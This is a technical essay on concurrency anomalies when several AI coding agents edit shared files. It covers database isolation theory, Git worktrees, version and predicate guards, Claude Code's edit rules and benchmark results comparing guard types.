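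When four agents wrote to one shared document, the check seemed to make contradictions more common. The tasks included rebalancing an investment portfolio and designing a software interface. The judge found contradictions in all 90 documents written with the check, compared with 77 of 90 (85.6%) without it. With the check, agents retried failed writes, and 53% of the intended contributions ended up in the document, compared with 25% without it, when agents overwrote each other. One agent might set the share of equities at 65% and the next at 60%, and the document would contain both figures.

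Part of the lower figure therefore comes from lost updates, because a document that has lost three quarters of its contributions has less in it to contradict. Even so, the result shows that an up-to-date read set doesn't make agents agree, since an agent can read the latest text and still add something incompatible with it. Khan recommends having agents take turns on such tasks. The judge's ratings call for some caution because Khan had not compared them with human ratings for this kind of question.

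### The cost of a broad read set

The more files an agent reads, the more likely it is that one of them changes before the agent writes. Suppose other writers change each file at random moments, at an average rate of r changes per hour. The chance that a particular file stays the same for T hours is exp(−rT). If the n files in the read set change independently of each other, the chance that all of them stay the same is the product of n such terms, exp(−nrT). The chance of at least one conflict is therefore

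P = 1 − exp(−nrT).

With 0.1 changes per file per hour and a task of 15 minutes, rT is 0.025, which gives the following results.

| Files in the read set | Chance of a conflict |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 40 | 63% |
| 100 | 92% |

A check on the target file alone would refuse about one write in 40, while a check on 40 files would refuse nearly two in three. The size of the read set and the length of the task affect this rate only through their product, so an agent that holds 40 files for 15 minutes runs the same risk as one that holds 10 files for an hour.

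The formula assumes that the agent reads everything at the start. If it reads the 40 files at a steady pace throughout the task, each is exposed for half as long on average, and the chance of a conflict falls to 39%.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because a single change often touches several files. If the 40 files formed ten groups of four that always changed together, the agent would face only ten independent sources of conflict, and the risk would fall to 22%. Other patterns raise the risk. Agents working on the same feature tend to read the files that the others are changing, so r for those files can be far above the repository's average.

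Lyu and colleagues point out that agents read many files, often searching whole repositories. On their conflict-heavy workloads, optimistic concurrency control restarted an agent's task an average of 0.95 times per trial.

Many of these conflicts don't matter. Lyu and colleagues give the example of an agent that adds one line to a log in CLAUDE.md, a file of project notes. STORM's rule would then refuse the next write from every agent that had read the notes, although none of them relied on that line. Liu and colleagues report the same problem within code files, where two agents editing different functions in one file block each other. Files that many agents need, such as the `__init__.py` files that tie Python packages together, become bottlenecks.

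Leaving such files out of the read set would avoid these benign blocks, but CLAUDE.md may also contain a rule that the agent must follow. Tracking functions instead of files would separate more harmless changes from harmful ones. Mraz and colleagues list the right unit, whether files, functions or the interfaces between components, as an open question. In the example, a stamp on the definition of the one table A's test uses would detect B's rename without being triggered by a new table elsewhere in schema.sql. But it would also miss a new rule in that other table that makes A's test data invalid.

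## Isolation anomalies in agents' work on shared files

An isolation anomaly is a wrong result that occurs only because several tasks interleaved their reads and writes. The lost update and the migration that broke after the column rename are both examples. Database researchers have defined several more, and their exact definitions are useful here because two failures that look alike in a repository can need different preconditions.

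### Dependencies and cycles

Adya (1999), in *Weak Consistency*, describes a concurrent run as a graph, with a node for each task and arrows between them. There is an arrow from task T to task U in three cases:

- U read a version that T wrote (a read dependency).
- U wrote the version that directly follows one T wrote (a write dependency).
- U wrote the version that directly follows one T read (an anti-dependency).

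Each arrow means that T comes before U in any serial order that could explain the run. For an anti-dependency, this is because T would otherwise have read U's version instead of the older one. If the arrows form a cycle, some task would have to come before itself, so no serial order fits. If there is no cycle, the tasks can always be listed so that every arrow points forward, and running them in that order gives the same result.

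In the rename example, agent A read schema.sql and agent B then overwrote it, which gives an arrow from A to B. B had searched migrate.py for "email" and found nothing, and A then wrote a version that contains the word. That gives an arrow from B to A and closes the cycle.

If B had never searched migrate.py, there would be only the arrow from A to B, and the run would be serializable with A first. The migration would still fail, but the cause would be B renaming a column without looking for its uses, a mistake that would have done the same damage if B had worked alone.

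Requiring the graph to have no cycles is somewhat too strict. An arrow records that a task read a file, whether or not the contents affected what the task did, so a run can contain a cycle and still end with the right result. Lyu and colleagues note that having no cycles is sufficient for serializability but not necessary.

*A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein et al., 1995) describes the anomalies in a shorthand that also works for files. r1[x] means task 1 reads x, w2[x] means task 2 writes x, and c1 means task 1 commits. In a shared folder, where each write takes effect immediately, c1 marks when the agent finishes task 1.

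### Dirty reads

In a dirty read, a task reads something that another task has written but not finished with:

w1[x] … r2[x] … (before task 1 commits or undoes its work)

Suppose agent A is refactoring load_rows, a function in migrate.py. Its first edit adds a parameter named "limit". Agent B then reads the file and writes a test that uses the parameter. A later decides the parameter is unnecessary and removes it, which breaks B's test.

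Adya divides this anomaly into two types. If A gives up and restores the old file, B has made an aborted read, because B relied on work that A undid. If A continues and finishes with a different version, B has made an intermediate read.

Validating B's read set stops the dirty read only if A edits migrate.py again before B writes. If B writes first, the check passes, because the file is still at the version B read and the version stamp doesn't record whether anyone has finished with the file.

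Adya points out that a database has to delay the second task's commit until the first has committed. A harness could do the same by holding B's write until A finishes, but A may take an hour. Giving A a private copy is usually more practical, because no other task can then read the half-finished version.

### Non-repeatable reads and read skew

In a non-repeatable read, a task reads the same item twice and gets two different values:

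r1[x] … w2[x] … c2 … r1[x] … c1

Suppose schema.sql limits customers' names to 50 characters. An agent reads this and edits migrate.py to cut longer names at 50. A person then raises the limit to 80. The agent rereads schema.sql and writes a test that checks that the migration preserves names of up to 80 characters. The test fails because migrate.py still cuts names at 50. The script and the test would both have used 80 if the person had changed the limit before the agent started, or 50 if the person had changed it after the agent finished.

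A check before each write doesn't prevent this anomaly if the harness keeps only the latest version of each file that the agent has read. Both checks pass, because schema.sql is unchanged when A writes migrate.py, and A has just read the new version when it writes tests.py. To prevent it, the harness would have to keep the oldest version A read of each file, hold back all of A's writes until the end of the task, and then validate the whole read set. If the edit to migrate.py has already taken effect, refusing the write to tests.py at least alerts A to the change.

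Read skew is the same problem spread over two items:

r1[x] … w2[x] … w2[y] … c2 … r1[y]

Berenson and colleagues give the example of a $40 transfer between two bank accounts that hold $100 in total. A task that reads one account before the transfer and the other after it gets the wrong total, although each balance was correct when it was read. This is read skew, and they treat the non-repeatable read as the special case in which the task reads the same item twice.

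Suppose agent A reads schema.sql, which has a column named "email". Agent B then correctly renames the column to "contact_email" in both schema.sql and migrate.py. When A reads migrate.py, it finds a step that fills "contact_email", but its context still contains the old schema, which has no such column. A may well conclude that migrate.py has a bug and change the name back. An ordinary program would only compute a wrong result from the inconsistent data, but a language model tends to look for an explanation of the mismatch and act on it.

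Validating A's read set prevents the false repair, because schema.sql has changed since A read it. Checking only the stamp on migrate.py doesn't, because A's copy of that file is up to date.

### Write skew

In write skew, each of two tasks reads what the other is about to change, and they write different items:

r1[x] … r2[y] … w1[y] … w2[x] … (both commit)

Suppose a service has two backends, and the files east.conf and west.conf each contain a switch that turns one of them on. At least one backend must stay on. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the constraint is

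east + west ≥ 1.

Agent A has to turn off the east backend for maintenance if the west one is on. Agent B has the same instructions with the names reversed. Each reads both backends' files and finds both on. A then sets east to 0 and B sets west to 0, so the service goes down. Each edit was correct given what its agent had read, and either agent working alone would have left one backend on.

Checking a stamp only on the target file allows both writes, because nobody else changed east.conf before A's write or west.conf before B's. Assigning each agent its own files also allows both. Checking every file an agent has read (its read set) stops the second write. If A writes first, B's copy of east.conf is out of date, so B has to reread it and leave the west backend on.

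The other remedy is to change the layout of the files. If both switches are in a single backends.conf, both agents write to the same file, and a stamp on the target is enough. *Aurora DSQL* (2026), which describes a database that doesn't prevent write skew by itself, reports that customers avoid the problem the same way, with table designs that force the two transactions to write to the same place. This works well for configuration files too, as long as the constraint is known in advance.

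### Phantoms

A phantom is an item that appears in the results of a search after a task has relied on those results. With P for the search condition, the pattern is

r1[P] … w2[y in P] … (before task 1 commits)

Suppose agent A has to rename load_rows to fetch_rows. It searches for the old name, finds it in migrate.py and tests.py, and starts editing. Agent B, which has also read migrate.py, adds a new file, report.py, that calls load_rows. A then finishes editing the two files it found, and report.py fails when somebody runs it.

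Stamps on the files that A found don't help, because nobody else has changed them. A stamp on report.py is impossible, since the file didn't exist when A searched. Adya treats a search as a read of every item it covers, including items that don't exist yet, which have an "unborn" version. A later write creates an anti-dependency on the search only if it changes which items match. A harness can follow the same rule by storing the list of matches and checking that a repeated search returns the same list before it accepts A's write.

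A stamp on the directory is a simpler alternative. Creating, deleting or renaming a file normally changes the modification time of the directory it is in, so the harness would detect report.py. But it would also refuse A's edit if someone had added an unrelated image. It would miss a call to load_rows that B added to an existing file, because editing a file in place doesn't change the directory's modification time. Detecting new files in subdirectories requires stamps on those directories too.

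Databases have the same choice between coarse and fine protection. Next-key locking locks each matching record and the gap after it, so nobody can insert anything there. *Nemo* (2026) also describes a method that locks whole partitions of the data, and criticises it for blocking too much. For agents, *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) requires a guard record for every registered search and for aggregates, such as a count or a sum. An aggregate needs its own stamp because it can change even when the items the agent opened do not.

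The order of the two tasks determines which check is needed. If B adds report.py before A writes, checking the stamp on A's search result detects the problem. If A finishes the rename first, its search result was still correct, so the harness has to check B's read set, which contains the old version of migrate.py. A harness needs both checks to prevent the failure in either order.

### The canary trace

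Lyu and colleagues recorded an anomaly of this type on a live Kubernetes cluster. Kubernetes runs programs on a group of machines. Each running service has a deployment, a description that includes the image (the packaged program to run). A faulty update had put the geo, profile and reservation deployments on the wrong image.

Agents A and B ran at the same time. A had to find and repair every affected deployment, a task from the incident-repair benchmark AIOpsLab. B had to prepare a canary release of the geo service, a copy that later receives a small share of the traffic as a trial. B's instructions were to read geo's current image and create a deployment named geo-canary with the same image.

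1. A lists the deployments and finds the three on the wrong image.
2. At 4.5 seconds, B reads geo's image, which is still the wrong one.
3. At 6.1 seconds, B creates geo-canary with that image.
4. At 8.2 seconds, A puts the correct image on its three deployments.

Both agents reported success, but geo-canary still had the wrong image. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had finished before A started, A would have found and repaired all four faulty deployments. Because geo-canary had no running copies yet, the error would have raised no alarm until the next release sent it traffic.

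The agents' write sets were disjoint, since A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one. The cycle arose because A overwrote the image that B had read, and B created a deployment that belonged in the list A had read. Lyu and colleagues conclude that dividing up the writes can't solve the problem, because it comes from what the agents read.

Only a stamp on A's list of deployments would have failed. When B created geo-canary, everything it had read was still current, so no check on B's write would have failed. When A made its repairs, nobody had changed geo, profile or reservation, so stamps on those three would have matched too. The failed check on the list would have made A list the deployments again, and A would probably have found the fourth.

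Lyu and colleagues say that no stronger model would have acted differently. That seems right for B but less certain for A. A's closing check listed geo-canary, and A judged it to be outside the incident. A more thorough agent might have compared geo-canary's image with the correct one. Depending on this would be risky, however, because the closing check could just as easily have come before B created the deployment.

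The trace shows that the anomaly can happen with real agents, but not how often it does. AIOpsLab's tasks are independent, so Lyu and colleagues wrote B's task themselves to produce a textbook conflict. Nothing in the sequence is specific to clusters. Many teams keep deployment descriptions as files in a repository, where A would edit three files and B would add a fourth.

### Isolation levels

Databases let developers choose an isolation level, which guarantees that certain anomalies cannot occur. Weaker levels allow more anomalies but require less waiting or fewer restarts. The table lists the main levels as Berenson and colleagues characterise them.

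| Level | Dirty read | Lost update | Non-repeatable read | Read skew | Write skew | Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read uncommitted | possible | possible | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Read committed | no | possible | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Repeatable read | no | no | no | no | no | possible |
| Snapshot isolation | no | no | no | no | possible | sometimes |
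| Serializable | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Under snapshot isolation, a transaction reads the data that was committed when it started, plus its own changes. It may commit only if no other transaction has since committed a write to an item that it also wrote. Berenson and colleagues call this rule first-committer-wins.

The number of anti-dependencies in a cycle explains most of the table. Read committed rules out cycles that have none. Snapshot isolation also rules out cycles with exactly one, which include the lost update, the non-repeatable read and read skew. Write skew has two, so it remains possible. Phantoms can produce either type of cycle, which is why the table says "sometimes". The renamed function and the canary each involve two anti-dependencies, so snapshot isolation would allow both.

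A shared folder without guards provides weaker isolation than any level in the table. Even read uncommitted prevents a task from overwriting an item that another unfinished task has written, but an ordinary folder does not.

### Separate worktrees

Many teams keep agents apart with Git worktrees. Each agent gets its own working directory, branch and index (the list of changes prepared for the next commit), while all the worktrees share one store of file versions. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) calls worktrees the cornerstone of parallel work by agents in 2026. They seem to help. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026), teams of agents scored 59.1% with worktrees and 56.1% in a shared workspace with instructions on one benchmark, and 63.3% and 55.5% on another.

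When an agent finishes, somebody merges its branch into the shared branch. For each file, Git compares the version the agent started from, the agent's version and the current shared version. If only one side changed a passage, Git takes that change, but if both sides changed it differently, Git reports a conflict.

Lyu and colleagues liken this arrangement to read committed and say that it therefore can't prevent failures like the canary. Snapshot isolation couldn't prevent them either, so the canary doesn't show which level is the better comparison. The anomalies that separate the two levels are cycles with exactly one anti-dependency. Read committed allows these cycles and snapshot isolation forbids them, according to Jepsen's *G-single*, a reference page from a project that tests databases.

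Worktrees prevent these anomalies, as long as each agent starts from one Git commit and merges once at the end. In the name-length example, the person's change never reaches A's directory, so A reads a limit of 50 both times. In the read skew example, A reads the old schema.sql and the old migrate.py, which agree. If two agents edit the same file, the merge keeps both changes or reports a conflict, so neither edit disappears silently.

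Write skew and the phantom are still possible with worktrees. If one branch turns off the east backend and the other turns off the west one, Git merges both without a conflict because they changed different files. In the phantom case, Git also merges the renamed function with the new report.py. This matches snapshot isolation, so describing worktrees as read committed understates the isolation they provide.

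The match isn't exact, because first-committer-wins normally applies to whole items, while Git applies its rule to passages of text. Two agents can therefore produce write skew inside a single file. In an example from *Aegis OS* (2026), which describes a system that gives coding agents private copies of a repository, one agent renames a function on line 1 while another adds a call to the old name on line 40. The merge succeeds, but the program is broken. The system can catch this error by running a compiler or another check on the merged text before any shared file changes, but a compiler would not detect a problem with two disabled backends. *Claim Plane* (2026) makes the general point that worktrees keep agents' files apart but don't establish that the changes are compatible.

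### When worktrees give less than a snapshot

Worktrees provide weaker isolation if an agent merges in others' changes during a task. Marcus' *Git Worktree Isolation* (2026), the design document of a system that runs several agents in parallel, explains why merging everything at the end isn't always possible. For example, a task that tests a widget needs the code from the task that builds it. If the testing agent starts after the widget's branch has been merged, with a new worktree and an empty context, it still works from one snapshot. But if an agent merges the shared branch into its own halfway through a task, its context contains text from before and after the merge, so non-repeatable reads and read skew become possible again.

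Updates can be lost even when each agent has its own worktree. Suppose agent A reads version 7 of migrate.py, then merges the shared branch, which contains version 8 with the person's date fix. A's directory now has version 8, but its context still has version 7. If A then writes the whole file based on version 7, the date fix disappears from A's branch. At the final merge, Git treats version 8 as the common starting point. Only A has changed the file since then, so Git accepts A's text and removes the fix without reporting a conflict. A stamp on the target, checked inside the worktree, would have stopped A's write. Agents that merge during a task therefore need this guard even though nobody else writes to their directory.

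Some tools deliberately let agents read unfinished work. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that copies the user's uncommitted changes into the agent's worktree and records them there as a baseline Git commit. When the agent finishes, the tool transfers only the changes made after that baseline. The user probably wants the agent to have the latest text, but reading uncommitted changes is a dirty read in database terms. If the user later discards their uncommitted changes, the agent's work may depend on code that never reached the shared branch.

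A worktree also isolates only files. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* warns that agents still share network ports, databases and external services unless somebody separates those too. If two agents each ran their own migrate.py against the same test database, each would then be testing against tables the other had altered. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code's worktrees also share the repository's .git directory, and a user's standing approval for a shell command in one worktree usually applies in all of them.

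### From a snapshot to a serializable merge

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) formalizes the argument that a snapshot is not enough and that the system must also check that the read set has not changed. With worktrees, this check belongs at the merge. For every file the agent read, the harness compares the blob identifier in the starting Git commit with the one on the shared branch. It also repeats the agent's searches on the shared branch, compares the results, and refuses the merge if any file or search result differs. In the backend example, the first merge succeeds, and the second fails because the other agent's switch has changed.

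This check stops write skew and phantoms, but it also refuses merges that would have been serializable. An example in the blog post *Serializable Isolation for Snapshot Databases* (2025) translates easily to files. Agent A reads schema.sql and edits migrate.py, while a person raises the limit on names in schema.sql without having read anything that A changed. The only dependency arrow runs from A to the person, so the run is equivalent to A going first. If the person merges first, the check still refuses A's merge.

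*Making Snapshot Isolation Serializable* (Fekete, Liarokapis and colleagues, 2005) proves that when a run under snapshot isolation isn't serializable, its graph has a cycle with two anti-dependencies in a row. The task in the middle has read something that another task overwrote, and has overwritten something that another task read. The blog post describes a narrower rule that aborts a transaction only if it is in this middle position with respect to concurrent transactions. A harness that used this rule would accept A's merge, because A overwrote nothing that the person had read. But it would have to keep the read sets of agents that have already merged for as long as any agent that overlapped with them is still working.

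The narrower rule isn't obviously better for teams. Accepting A's merge leaves a migration that cuts names at 50 characters when the table now allows 80. That is a legitimate serial result, since A would have written the same code if it had gone first, but the person would probably have preferred A to read the new limit. The broader check causes more repeated work but keeps the agents' edits closer to the current state of the files.

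Khan's measurements suggest that validating reads can add few tokens. In sessions with two families of models, validation increased token use by about 8% on one of three workloads and added no clear overhead on the others, while locking multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with one model and 2.3 with the other. Each refusal in those sessions discarded a single round of reading and generating, whereas a refused merge can put hours of work in doubt. The figures are therefore weak evidence about checks that run only at the end of a long task.

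## Conditions on content instead of versions

Suppose migrate.py begins with the team's change log, written as dated comments. An agent reads the file at version 7 and starts composing an edit to one of its functions. Meanwhile, a person adds a line to the log and saves the file as version 8. A guard that compares version stamps rejects the agent's edit, although the new log line is unrelated to it. The agent has to reread the file and resend the same edit.

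A refusal is a benign block when the write would have been safe. Version stamps make such blocks unavoidable, because a stamp shows that a file has changed but not whether the change affects the write.

A predicate guard instead tests the facts on which the write depends. Let u be the proposed write, s the state of the files when u would take effect, and P(u, s) a condition that is true if u is safe in s. Then:

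- a version guard accepts u if the current version equals the version the agent read;
- a predicate guard accepts u if P(u, s) is true.

For the migration step that fills the "email" column, P could be "the customers table in schema.sql has a column named email". Agent B's rename makes P false, so the guard blocks the step. Adding a comment or another table to schema.sql leaves P true, so the guard allows the step.

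Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, use such a predicate to classify the changes that can happen between a read and a write:

- An **invalidating** change makes P false.
- A **predicate-preserving** change gives something the agent read a new version but leaves P true.
- An **irrelevant** change touches nothing the agent read.

A predicate guard refuses the write only after an invalidating change, while a version guard also refuses it after a predicate-preserving one.

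Predicate guards don't make runs serializable, though, because they check only the facts that somebody thought to put into P, and so accept writes from an agent whose copy is out of date. If the new log line had been "load_rows is going away, use fetch_rows", an agent that read it would have written a different edit, but a predicate about the email column would still be true.

### Exact string replacement

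Coding agents already use a simple predicate guard whenever they edit by exact string replacement. The predicate is

number of times the old passage occurs in the current file = 1.

The sample code in Anthropic's documentation for its text editor tool counts occurrences of the text to be replaced before it changes the file. If it finds none, or more than one, it returns an error and leaves the file unchanged.

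If the check passes, the edit replaces the passage and keeps everything before and after it, including anything other people have added since the agent read the file. In the earlier example of a lost update, an exact replacement would have kept the person's date fix. If the fix had been inside the passage the agent quoted, the match would have failed.

antirez, the programmer who created the Redis database, describes this kind of edit as check-and-set, another name for compare-and-swap, and gives two reasons for requiring the old text. The user may be editing the same file or may have switched branches, and the model may simply be wrong about what a line contains. A version stamp handles only the first problem. An agent whose stamp is current can still misremember a line, and the exact match catches that too.

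A match proves little about the text around the passage. Suppose migrate.py contains these lines:

```
rows = load_rows(source)
save(rows)
```

The agent has to skip customers without an email address, so it replaces `save(rows)` with `save([r for r in rows if r["email"]])`. This works as long as `load_rows` returns each row as a dictionary keyed by column name. Before the edit arrives, a person changes the first line to `load_rows(source, as_tuples=True)` to save memory, and the rows become plain sequences without column names. The text `save(rows)` still occurs exactly once, so the edit goes through, and the script fails on the first row.

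A unique match can also be in the wrong place. Suppose `limit = 50` occurs once, in the function that handles customers' names, and the agent prepares an edit to raise it to 60. Before the agent submits the edit, somebody changes that limit to 80 and adds a function for phone numbers that contains `limit = 50`. The old text still occurs exactly once, so the agent's edit succeeds and changes the limit on phone numbers.

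A content check can also let the same insertion through twice. To insert a line, the agent usually quotes an existing line and replaces it with that line plus the new one, so the quoted text stays in the file. If the harness's reply is lost and the agent repeats the edit, the check passes again and the file ends up with the new line twice. A version stamp would prevent this because the first edit changed the version. The content check would also prevent it if the first edit had removed the quoted text.

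Quoting more text makes the check stricter. If the agent had quoted both lines of the first example, the match would have failed, because the person had changed one of them. Quoting the name function's first line along with the limit would have prevented the mistake with the phone numbers. Quoting the entire file would make the edit a compare-and-swap on the file's full content. But a longer passage is more likely to contain a harmless change. If a formatter alters the indentation inside it, the result is a benign block. Anthropic notes that a difference of one whitespace character is enough for Claude Code's Edit tool to fail to find a match. Edit tools generally require only that the passage be unique, so the model has little reason to quote more.

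No quotation from migrate.py, however long, would reveal that a column in schema.sql has a new name.

### Line tags as a cheaper match

The model has to generate the quoted text token by token, which is slow on a home computer and wasteful when the edit deletes a long passage. antirez designed a cheaper version for an agent that runs on local hardware. The reading and searching tools show each line with its number and a four-character tag, a checksum computed from the line's text:

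```
41:Q8fA rows = load_rows(source)
42:rA3_ save(rows)
```

To change line 42, the agent sends the line number, the tag and the new text. The harness can compute the checksum of the current line 42 and refuse the edit if it doesn't match the tag. A tag takes about 2.5 tokens on average. If each of its four characters can have 64 values, there are about 17 million possible tags, so a changed line would rarely have the same tag by chance. antirez hasn't measured the savings but found edits much faster, and also more reliable, with DeepSeek v4 Flash.

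Line tags and quoted text can give different results for the same edit. If somebody inserts a line near the top of the file, `save(rows)` moves to line 43 and the agent's edit fails, whereas an exact replacement would still have found it. Identical lines have identical tags, so in code with many lines that contain only a closing bracket, an insertion can move a different bracket to the expected position. The edit then passes the check and changes the wrong line. This is less likely when an edit replaces several lines at once, because all of their tags have to match.

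A custom edit format can also conflict with a model's training. Willison (2026) relays a report that newer Claude models, including Opus 4.8, sometimes add invented fields when they call the edit tool of Pi, a harness from another developer. The edits are usually right, but Pi rejects the calls as malformed and the model has to try again. The suspected cause is that Anthropic trained these models on Claude Code's edit tool.

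### Claude Code's rules for Edit and Write

Until July 2026, Claude Code combined the exact match with a check on the file's version. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, releases before 2.1.208 refused any edit to a file that the agent hadn't read in the conversation or that had changed on disk since the agent read it. Version 2.1.228, listed in Anthropic's release notes under 11 August 2026, relaxed the rule for whole-file writes, which had required every model to read an existing file before overwriting it.

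Under the rules in force in December 2026, the old text in an edit must still match exactly and occur only once, unless the agent asks to replace every occurrence. The other conditions depend on what the agent has read:

| State of the file | Edit | Write |
|---|---|---|
| Never read; the model is Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 or older | refuses | refuses |
| Never read; newer model | allows if reading the file would need no permission prompt and the Read tool is available | allows on the same two conditions |
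| Read only in part, because the file was too long | treats the file as unread | refuses, whatever the model |
| Changed on disk since the last read | allows if the file as it now stands contains the old text exactly, with no doubt about which occurrence to replace, and reading the file would need no permission prompt | not documented |

The agent also can't use Write to overwrite a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, unless it has read the notebook. It can create new files without a prior read. A search that prints none of a file's text doesn't count as reading it.

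Anthropic argues that edits to changed files can be allowed because the tool matches the old text against the current content. This prevents lost updates, since everything outside the matched passage survives. The tool's result also includes a notice that the file has other changes, so that the model rereads it before making an edit that depends on them. However, the notice arrives only after the first edit has taken effect. In the `as_tuples` example, the script would already be broken, although the notice would give the agent a reason to look at the file and find out why.

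The relaxation also lets an agent edit a file it knows only from other sources, such as an error message or a repository-wide search. If the agent has the text slightly wrong, the match fails and the file stays unchanged.

A whole-file write has no such protection, because it contains no old text to compare. If a newer model overwrites migrate.py without reading it, anything the model doesn't reproduce is lost. The two conditions for an unread file don't prevent this, because they concern whether the agent could read the file, and it can satisfy both without reading any of it. Overwriting unread text is reasonable when an agent regenerates a report from scratch, but risky for a file that people also edit by hand.

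According to Anthropic, Claude uses Edit for partial changes, which makes accidents less common, but no check enforces this. Anthropic's reference doesn't state what Write does with a file that has changed since the agent read it, so users can't assume that it will reject the edit. A team that wants the stricter rule can add a hook that rejects a Write to an existing file unless the agent has read the current version.

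### ShiftGuard's comparison of guards

ShiftGuard, the test system in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measures how often different guards stop harmful and harmless writes. It has sixteen operations an agent might carry out on a company's computer systems, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting somebody a role. Each operation changes one row of a PostgreSQL database and has a predicate that checks that the row is in the right state, policy allows the action, the data is intact and nobody has already carried out the action.

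One operation promotes a snapshot, a saved copy of a dataset, to official use. In simplified form, the predicate guard is a single database statement:

```
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 42
  AND validation = 'PASSED' AND policy = 'ALLOWED'
  AND integrity = 'OK' AND promoted = false
```

If any condition is false, the statement changes nothing. The version guard replaces the last two lines with `AND version = 17`, where 17 is the version the agent read. ShiftGuard also tests a global-epoch guard, which compares one counter for the whole system. Git applies a similar rule to shared branches. It normally refuses an upload if the branch has any commit that the uploader lacks, whichever files that commit changed.

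The three guards react differently to changes that happen after the agent reads the snapshot at version 17:

| Change before the write | Global epoch | Version | Predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails; version becomes 18 | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| An audit field changes; version becomes 18 | refuses | refuses | allows |
| A monitoring note appears elsewhere; version stays 17 | refuses | allows | allows |

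Zheng and colleagues ran every operation 20 times under each of eleven conditions, which gives 3,520 decisions per guard. In one condition nothing interfered. In the other ten, a second program made a change just before the agent's write. There were five kinds of harmful change, each paired with a harmless counterpart. A script stood in for the agent and always proposed the right action for the state it had seen. A separate checker then checked the outcome in the database.

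| Method | Unsafe writes, share of all decisions | Harmless races blocked | Safe completions, share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct write, no guard | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global-epoch guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

Several of these figures follow from the test's design and shouldn't be read as rates for real systems. The 45.5% for unguarded writes is 5/11, and five of the eleven conditions were harmful, so an unguarded write did damage every time it could. The version guard's 80% fits a test in which four of the five harmless changes gave the row a new version. The predicate guard's two zeros show that the mechanism works when the predicate covers everything that can go wrong, as it did here. The guard and the checker were separate programs, but the same team developed both for the same sixteen operations.

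Safe completions include cases where the other program had already produced the result the agent wanted. These cases account for about 20 percentage points of each guard's figure, which is how the predicate guard could score higher than a direct write.

In a second set of runs, other programs made changes at random moments while the agents paused, as they would to think. With 16 writers each making 20 changes a second and pauses of 0.3 seconds, the version guard's benign blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%. When 70% of changes were harmless, the predicate guard completed 77.8% of attempts safely, the version guard 33.5% and the global-epoch guard 3.5%. No repository changes that fast, but agents also pause for much longer than 0.3 seconds when composing an edit.

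In the first set of runs, the median check took 0.10 milliseconds with a version and 0.19 with a predicate, so speed isn't a reason to prefer one guard to another. PostgreSQL's serializable transactions, which read the row again and tested the same conditions, safely completed the same number of actions as the predicate guard, but they took 0.68 milliseconds and had to retry whenever the row had changed.

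A model's stated confidence doesn't replace a guard. In simulated runs with real language models, 87% of proposals came with a stated confidence in the top tenth of the scale. Zheng and colleagues scored how well confidence separated safe proposals from unsafe ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The models scored between 0.40 and 0.57, and models with around 30 billion parameters did no better than small ones. This is to be expected, because a model has no information about changes made after its read.

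### Who supplies the version stamp

A version guard needs the version that the agent read, which either the model or the harness can supply. Zheng and colleagues compared the two sources on 3,456 proposals from three small open models. Each proposal included the version number that the model gave for the file it had read. When the guard used that number, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, compared with none when it used the number that the harness had recorded at the read.

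The failure needs a particular coincidence:

1. The harness shows the model a row at version 17.
2. The model writes 18 in its proposal, perhaps because it gives the version that its own write would create.
3. Somebody withdraws the approval for the action, which takes the row to version 18.
4. The guard compares 18 with 18 and accepts the write.

How often this happens depends on how accurately a model copies the version number. Phi-4-mini gave a wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to an unsafe write. Llama-3.2-3B, which the researchers tested separately, had rates of 36.5% and 14.8%. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number accurately and stayed at or below 1.1%. Wrong numbers also caused unnecessary refusals, because they fail the check even when nothing has changed.

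The models in this test are much weaker than those in current coding agents, which probably copy a short number correctly nearly every time. Still, the harness already has the number, so there is little reason to have the model copy it.

The type of stamp should also matter, although ShiftGuard tested only counters. A model can easily produce a counter's next value by accident, but it has practically no chance of guessing the hash of text that someone else has yet to write, so a miscopied hash would lead to a refusal. GitHub's interface, in which the caller passes a blob identifier, is therefore less exposed to the problem than one that takes a counter. Exact string replacement has the same advantage, since a misquoted passage usually matches nothing.

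### Facts missing from the predicate

Zheng and colleagues tested incomplete predicates by removing one condition at a time and replaying the models' proposals. The share of decisions that led to an unsafe write was 8.0% without the policy condition, 6.4% without the condition on the row's state, and 4.0% without the check for an action already carried out.

Removing the integrity condition did no harm, but only because the check for a completed action caught the same cases. When the researchers removed both, half-finished actions got through. A predicate can therefore pass its tests with a condition missing, then fail later when somebody removes another condition that seemed redundant.

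A condition can also rely on outdated information. When the guard read the policy from a cache that updated slowly, it missed recent withdrawals of permission. When it queried a separate authorization service before the write, 9.1% of scripted decisions were unsafe because permission could be withdrawn between the response and the write.

ShiftGuard then added five hazards that its predicates didn't mention. The predicate guard let all five through in every one of 20 trials each, and the checker marked all of those writes as unsafe. The version guard did better:

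| Operation | What changed after the read | Predicate guard | Version guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote a snapshot | Somebody promoted a newer snapshot of the same dataset | allows | refuses |
| Grant a role | The approval expired | allows | refuses |
| Replace a compromised credential | Another replacement was already under way | allows | refuses |
| Delete an unused file | A new job began to refer to the file | allows | allows |
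| Give a job more machines | The shared quota ran out | allows | allows |

The version guard stopped three hazards that nobody had listed, because each changed the row the agent had read. It missed the last two because each changed a different table, which left the row's version the same. The global-epoch guard also missed both, because its counter didn't cover those tables.

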